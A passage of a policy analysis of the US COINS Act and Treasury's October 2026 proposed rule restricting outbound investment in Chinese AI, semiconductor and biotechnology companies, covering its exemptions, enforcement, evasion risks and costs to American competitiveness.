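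Suppose a private Chinese company owns 40 percent of an AI developer run from Singapore, and a contract lets it choose the developer's chief executive. If other Chinese persons hold no shares or votes and most directors come from outside China, the 2024 rule would usually not cover the developer, but the Act could. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs say only that the Act "may broaden" the definition, because Treasury has to define direction or control by regulation.

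The Act also covers Americans at foreign funds who direct notifiable deals, which the 2024 rule does not. It lets Treasury add any other kind of transaction that contributes to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, again after consultation and public comment.

### Exemptions and help for investors

Treasury may now exempt any deal below a value it chooses, including the small direct share purchases that the 2024 rule covers. The Act also exempts many financial services, including bank lending, underwriting, custody and equity research, and keeps the exemption for publicly traded securities. It exempts contracts connected with a deal unless they transfer technology or technical knowledge. Treasury could use its power to add transactions to cover those contracts, though the wording itself does not ban them.

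The Act also gives investors some protection. They will be able to ask Treasury confidentially whether a deal would be prohibited, though the answer will not be binding. This is the closest the Act comes to case-by-case review, but officials would only advise on what the rules cover, not negotiate conditions. Treasury must consider voluntary disclosure when it penalizes a violation, and it bears the burden of proof.

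The Act permits but does not require a public database of covered foreign persons. Companies could petition for removal, and outsiders could submit evidence that a company belongs in the database. It would save investors some work, but under the Act it would not be exhaustive, so a company's absence would not prove that a deal was allowed.

### Sanctions and allies

The sanctions powers are a much weaker version of Barr's bill, H.R. 760. They borrow its language about significant operations in China's defense and surveillance sectors, but they allow the president to act where the bill required him to. Under this section, he can only bar Americans from buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt, and cannot freeze its property. The power is still useful because it has no exemption for publicly traded shares and also covers the private companies that Bauerle Danzman wanted Congress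 to include.

The president must also report on whether companies on five other US blacklists, including the Entity List, qualify for Treasury's military-industrial list. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs describe this report as annual, but the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments* requires it every two years, starting by December 2027.

The brief also overstates what the law requires on work with allies. It lists "requires multilateral engagement" among the Act's main features, but the text provides only that Treasury "should" coordinate with allied governments, encourage them to adopt similar rules and develop a strategy for doing so. The firm requirement is to report to Congress on any such strategy and the obstacles to it, within a year of the new regulations and for four years after that.

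### Deadlines, money and expiry

Treasury has until March 13, 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue regulations on reporting. The Act sets no deadline for regulations on bans. Treasury and Commerce officials must testify to Congress by December 18, 2026, and Treasury's first annual report on enforcement and notifications is due in June 2027.

The Act authorizes $150 million "for each of the first two fiscal years" that begin after enactment (2027 and 2028), or $300 million in all. Congress has to appropriate the money separately. H.R. 6349 would have authorized $25 million a year for a similarly designed program.

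The title expires on December 18, 2032. It leaves the president's emergency powers intact, so a later president could keep limits in place after that date by continuing to renew the emergency behind Executive Order 14105.

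## The brief's questions about scope and enforcement, tested

Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs end the brief with questions for Congress, and the new statute made some of them moot. In the December 2024 Congressional Research Service version, they asked how much the government could see of US investment in China without a notification or review process, and how to divide the work between national security and economic agencies. Both questions were gone from the brief by March 2026. By then, Congress had put Treasury in charge, and investors had been filing notifications for more than a year.

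Sutter and her coauthor now ask how Treasury plans to carry out the COINS Act, and whether the exemptions for passive investment might let Americans contribute to Chinese technology with both civilian and military uses. They used to ask how best to choose the sectors, and now ask whether Treasury will set criteria for adding new ones and whether Congress should widen the list itself. Their question about American competitiveness has hardly changed. They don't ask about enforcement directly, but it is part of carrying out the Act.

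Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 gives provisional answers to several of these questions. The public can comment on it until December 7.

### Which technologies to cover

The proposal would ban investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term is the Trump administration's new name for AI and is not limited to machines that outthink people. The proposal would also remove the computing thresholds and the notifiable tier for AI. Goujon and Bouchaud of Rhodium Group report that the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

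The US fund in the Shanghai deal can now buy its stake and report it afterward, but under the proposal it could not buy the stake at all. The ban would apply regardless of how much computing the company had used, whether it had learned from an older model, or whether it had any military customers. A fund that bought its shares before the new rule took effect could keep them, because the proposal is not retroactive, but it could not join a later private funding round.

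Goujon and Bouchaud attribute the change to the speed of AI progress, which has left no single benchmark that can identify the advanced models. Under a flat ban, investors also don't have to add up the computing used for every earlier model. But the rule would treat a developer of warehouse robots like a developer of the most capable language models. Treasury could have required reports on all AI deals and banned only the more dangerous ones, though it would then have needed another way to identify them.

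The proposal keeps two tiers for chips, banned deals and deals that must be reported, and moves more work into the banned tier. Rhodium lists among the additions inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography (the generation of chip printing before extreme ultraviolet), the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors, and radiation-hardened chips. The ban would also cover optical components for AI data centers and more work on compound semiconductors, which are made from materials such as silicon carbide instead of plain silicon. Investors would have to report deals involving any other chip, as well as equipment for testing chips or making older kinds.

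Some of those reportable deals would become illegal because of who the target is. The proposal adds the Pentagon's 1260H List of Chinese military companies and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies to the blacklists that already have this effect. According to Rhodium, a deal would be illegal even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the target were listed. Since every AI deal would already be illegal, this rule would mainly affect deals involving ordinary chips.

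Biotechnology is the largest addition. Congress did not name it in the Act, but Treasury included it under its power to add sectors, as Newsroom America reported in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). According to WilmerHale's summary, the ban covers dangerous pathogens, toxins and explosives, as well as biofuels, brain-computer interfaces and pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines and gene therapies. Most of the biotechnology categories have no technical thresholds. Goujon and Bouchaud had expected Treasury to begin by requiring reports to learn where the risks lay, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses.

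Treasury's stated reasons include biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, China's development of its own military and surveillance technology, and harm to American supply chains, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The supply-chain reason goes well beyond the original case for limits, which concerned military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. It could also justify adding many other industries, so it does little to answer the brief's question about criteria. The proposed rule would ban investment in nearly all private Chinese AI companies and much of the Chinese drug industry, so Wiley's description of its changes in scope as "modest" is hard to accept.

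The proposal also makes smaller changes to the program's reach, including adding countries. Wiley's list of the added countries matches the Act's, except that it omits Venezuela. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes the Act as covering "Venezuela under the Maduro regime". US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, which may explain the difference.

The other change, Wiseman and Tang report, is that the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, a minimum that the Act left Treasury to set. This would benefit individuals who put small sums into start-ups more than venture funds, whose investments are usually far larger.

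### Whether passive investment should stay exempt

Treasury exempts most purchases of listed shares because it is targeting investment that brings advice, contacts and standing along with money. According to the brief, some Members of Congress say that portfolio investment also supports Chinese companies in strategic sectors, and they want to regulate it too. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs take neither side, but in March 2026 they asked whether the exemptions might help China develop dual-use technology.

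In most stock market trades, one investor pays another and the company receives nothing. A higher share price still helps the company raise money more cheaply later and pay its staff in shares. The critics' case is stronger for newly issued shares, because the American investor's money goes straight to the company. Treasury's December 2025 guidance made some of these purchases easier.

The exemption can also be defended on practical grounds. An index fund may own shares in hundreds of Chinese companies, and a small shareholder cannot expect each one to tell it privately what it is building. Extending the investor's duty of inquiry to every such holding would take a lot of work and probably produce little information.

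Wiseman and Tang report that the proposal would continue to exclude stock purchases. The flat AI ban would make this exemption more important. The US fund could not buy into the Shanghai company while it was private, but could buy its shares on the Hong Kong exchange once it listed, even though its technology and customers were the same. That result makes sense if the danger lies in American advice and connections, but much less sense if it lies in the money, because a company usually raises far more when it lists than in its first funding rounds.

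The Act's sanctions powers offer a middle course because they have no exemption for listed shares. Used regularly, they would cover the clearest cases and otherwise leave index funds alone, but they would miss a general-purpose AI developer with no known military work.

### Whether Treasury can enforce the rules

The U.S. Department of the Treasury says in its proposal that it received about 100 notifications in 21 months, the main figure on compliance. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. Treasury says it has also been watching investments that investors failed to report or that the rule may have banned.

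The number of filings shows that a varied group of investors knows about the rule and files. It doesn't show what share of reportable deals they reported, because nobody has published a reliable total for comparison. It also doesn't show how many investors gave up a deal because of the rule, which may be the rule's main effect. A hundred filings could mean almost complete compliance in a market that has shrunk or poor compliance in a more active one.

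The first penalty is better evidence of Treasury's ability to find violations. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that in April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, did not report the investment, and Treasury discovered it through its own monitoring. The fine was more than twice the sum invested and a little over half the maximum.

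It is moderately encouraging that Treasury found such a small investment, made inside China by a Chinese fund. The case also shows that the duties of American parent companies have some force. But it was easy to prove, since Treasury only had to establish that the deal was reportable and had not been reported, not that an investor knew, or should have known, about a secret military contract. Under the proposal, the same investment would be above the $50,000 floor, and Amidi would have had to try to prevent it instead of reporting it.

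The case also took time. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) reported in May 2025 that Treasury was already pursuing possible violators. Treasury imposed the Amidi penalty in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Staffing may be one constraint. The Act authorizes large sums, but Skadden noted in January 2026 that the budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new staff. The proposal would require Treasury staff to cover more countries and technologies, and to use a definition of a Chinese company that is harder to apply.

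The new definition addresses companies such as Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus's move to Singapore complicated Treasury's review of Benchmark's investment. A start-up may be able to avoid the 2024 rule's tests of management and ownership, since its managers can relocate and international investors can bring Chinese ownership below half.

The proposal adds two tests. A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen, company or government body could direct its management through shares, a contract or any other means. Its principal place of business could also be where it carries on its main activities, even if it gives a different address for its headquarters. If the Shanghai company's managers moved to Singapore but its engineers stayed behind, it would probably still count as Chinese under the place-of-business test. If the engineers moved too, but a founder with Chinese citizenship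 kept control with 30 percent of the shares, the control test could apply instead.

These tests would make it much harder to escape the rule by changing addresses, but they would also make honest compliance harder. An investor can read a share register, but control "by contract, or otherwise" may rest on an agreement the investor has never seen. The control test may also be too broad, since it could bring a Singapore company under the ban because the person running it is a Chinese engineer who has lived there for 20 years. Rhodium expects the new definition to cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

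Export controls offer a longer record of how companies get around such rules. In her September 2025 report on chip export controls (R48642), Sutter described restrictions that missed unlisted affiliates such as Honor, the phone brand that Huawei sold in 2020. She also described chips designed to fall just under the performance thresholds, and the limits of a standard that depends on what the exporter knows. Her report covers goods and technology, so applying its findings to investment is an inference, and some apply better than others.

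The problem of unlisted affiliates applies only partly to the outbound program, because the program depends mainly on what a company does rather than whether it is listed. The problem could still arise where a listing turns a reportable deal into a banned one. Including affiliates in that test would help, but a business that a listed company has sold may no longer count as an affiliate.

The risk that companies will design products to fall just under a threshold is probably lower for investment limits than for export limits. An American chip company that stays just under an export limit keeps its access to a huge market, whereas a Chinese start-up that held back its product to stay eligible for American money would be giving up performance for funds it could often raise at home. The flat AI ban would remove the incentive in AI, but some would remain in chips, where the proposal still separates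 banned work from reportable work.

Of the problems with export controls, the weakness of a knowledge standard applies most closely to investment rules. An investor may not find out who uses a company's model, just as an exporter may not find out who finally uses a chip. In both cases, the people who know most are in China and may have good reasons to hide what they know. The flat ban would reduce this problem, because an investor can usually tell whether a company develops AI at all. But the new control test would bring part of it back, because the investor would have to find out who really runs the company.

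The AI ban would also reduce what Treasury learns from investors. A fund that backs a Chinese AI company below the prohibited level now has to tell Treasury about it. Under the proposal, such a fund would either stay away or break the law, and it would not send a report in either case. Treasury would then depend on its own monitoring and on tips to learn about American money in private Chinese AI. The ban would therefore revive the brief's 2024 question about what the government can see.

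### What the rules may cost the United States

The brief's question about competitiveness concerns the United States "as a destination for investment". The business groups it cites worry instead that foreign companies will take any share of the Chinese market that American companies lose. A rule could cause one of these harms without the other, and there is little evidence on either.

The clearest warnings about lost business in China come from biotechnology. In *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right*, Gerrish (2026), a former deputy US trade representative, argues that the proposed ban would cut American companies off from promising drugs without slowing China much. He writes that Chinese companies produced nearly half of the new molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025, up from 17 percent a decade earlier. If that is right, the usual argument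 for limits, that American investors take know-how to China, applies poorly here, because an American company that buys into a Chinese drug developer is often trying to bring know-how home.

But Gerrish's main example, Merck's 2022 license for an experimental cancer drug from the Chinese company Kelun-Biotech, does not fully support him. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proposal would not restrict licensing deals. Merck could therefore still license the drug, although the ban could apply if the funding it promised as part of the deal bought shares in Kelun. The proposal would do more harm to American venture funds and to drug companies that want to buy a Chinese developer or set up a joint venture with one.

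The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger patent rights, supported Treasury's security aims but also warned of unintended harm to American biotechnology (C4IP (2026)). Treasury could answer much of this criticism by keeping the ban for pathogens, toxins and other work with clear military uses, and asking only for reports on investments in ordinary medicines. Treasury would then learn how much American money goes into Chinese drug development before deciding whether to stop it.

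The effect on the United States as a destination would come mostly through people and funds. The proposal would require American executives at foreign companies to notify Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct. Goujon and Bouchaud report a concern that the rules make Americans a liability to their employers. A fund in London or Singapore might respond by keeping Americans off its investment committee or basing its Asia team outside New York. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it happening on any scale.

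The usual reply to both worries is that allies should adopt similar rules, so that a French or Japanese investor could not take the American's place. The brief's December 2024 version notes that the G7 countries recognized a role for limits on outbound investment in May 2023, that the US and EU restated their common interest in the subject in April 2024, and that South Korea and Taiwan already had rules of their own. The European Commission was then considering new measures, and more than a year later Skadden still described the EU as considering a program. European investors may therefore remain free for some time to make deals that Americans cannot.

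Rhodium expects Washington to use the economic security terms in its recent trade deals to press its trading partners harder. Goujon and Bouchaud say Beijing is building up its own outbound restrictions, and they think the two sets of rules could strain an already shaky truce.
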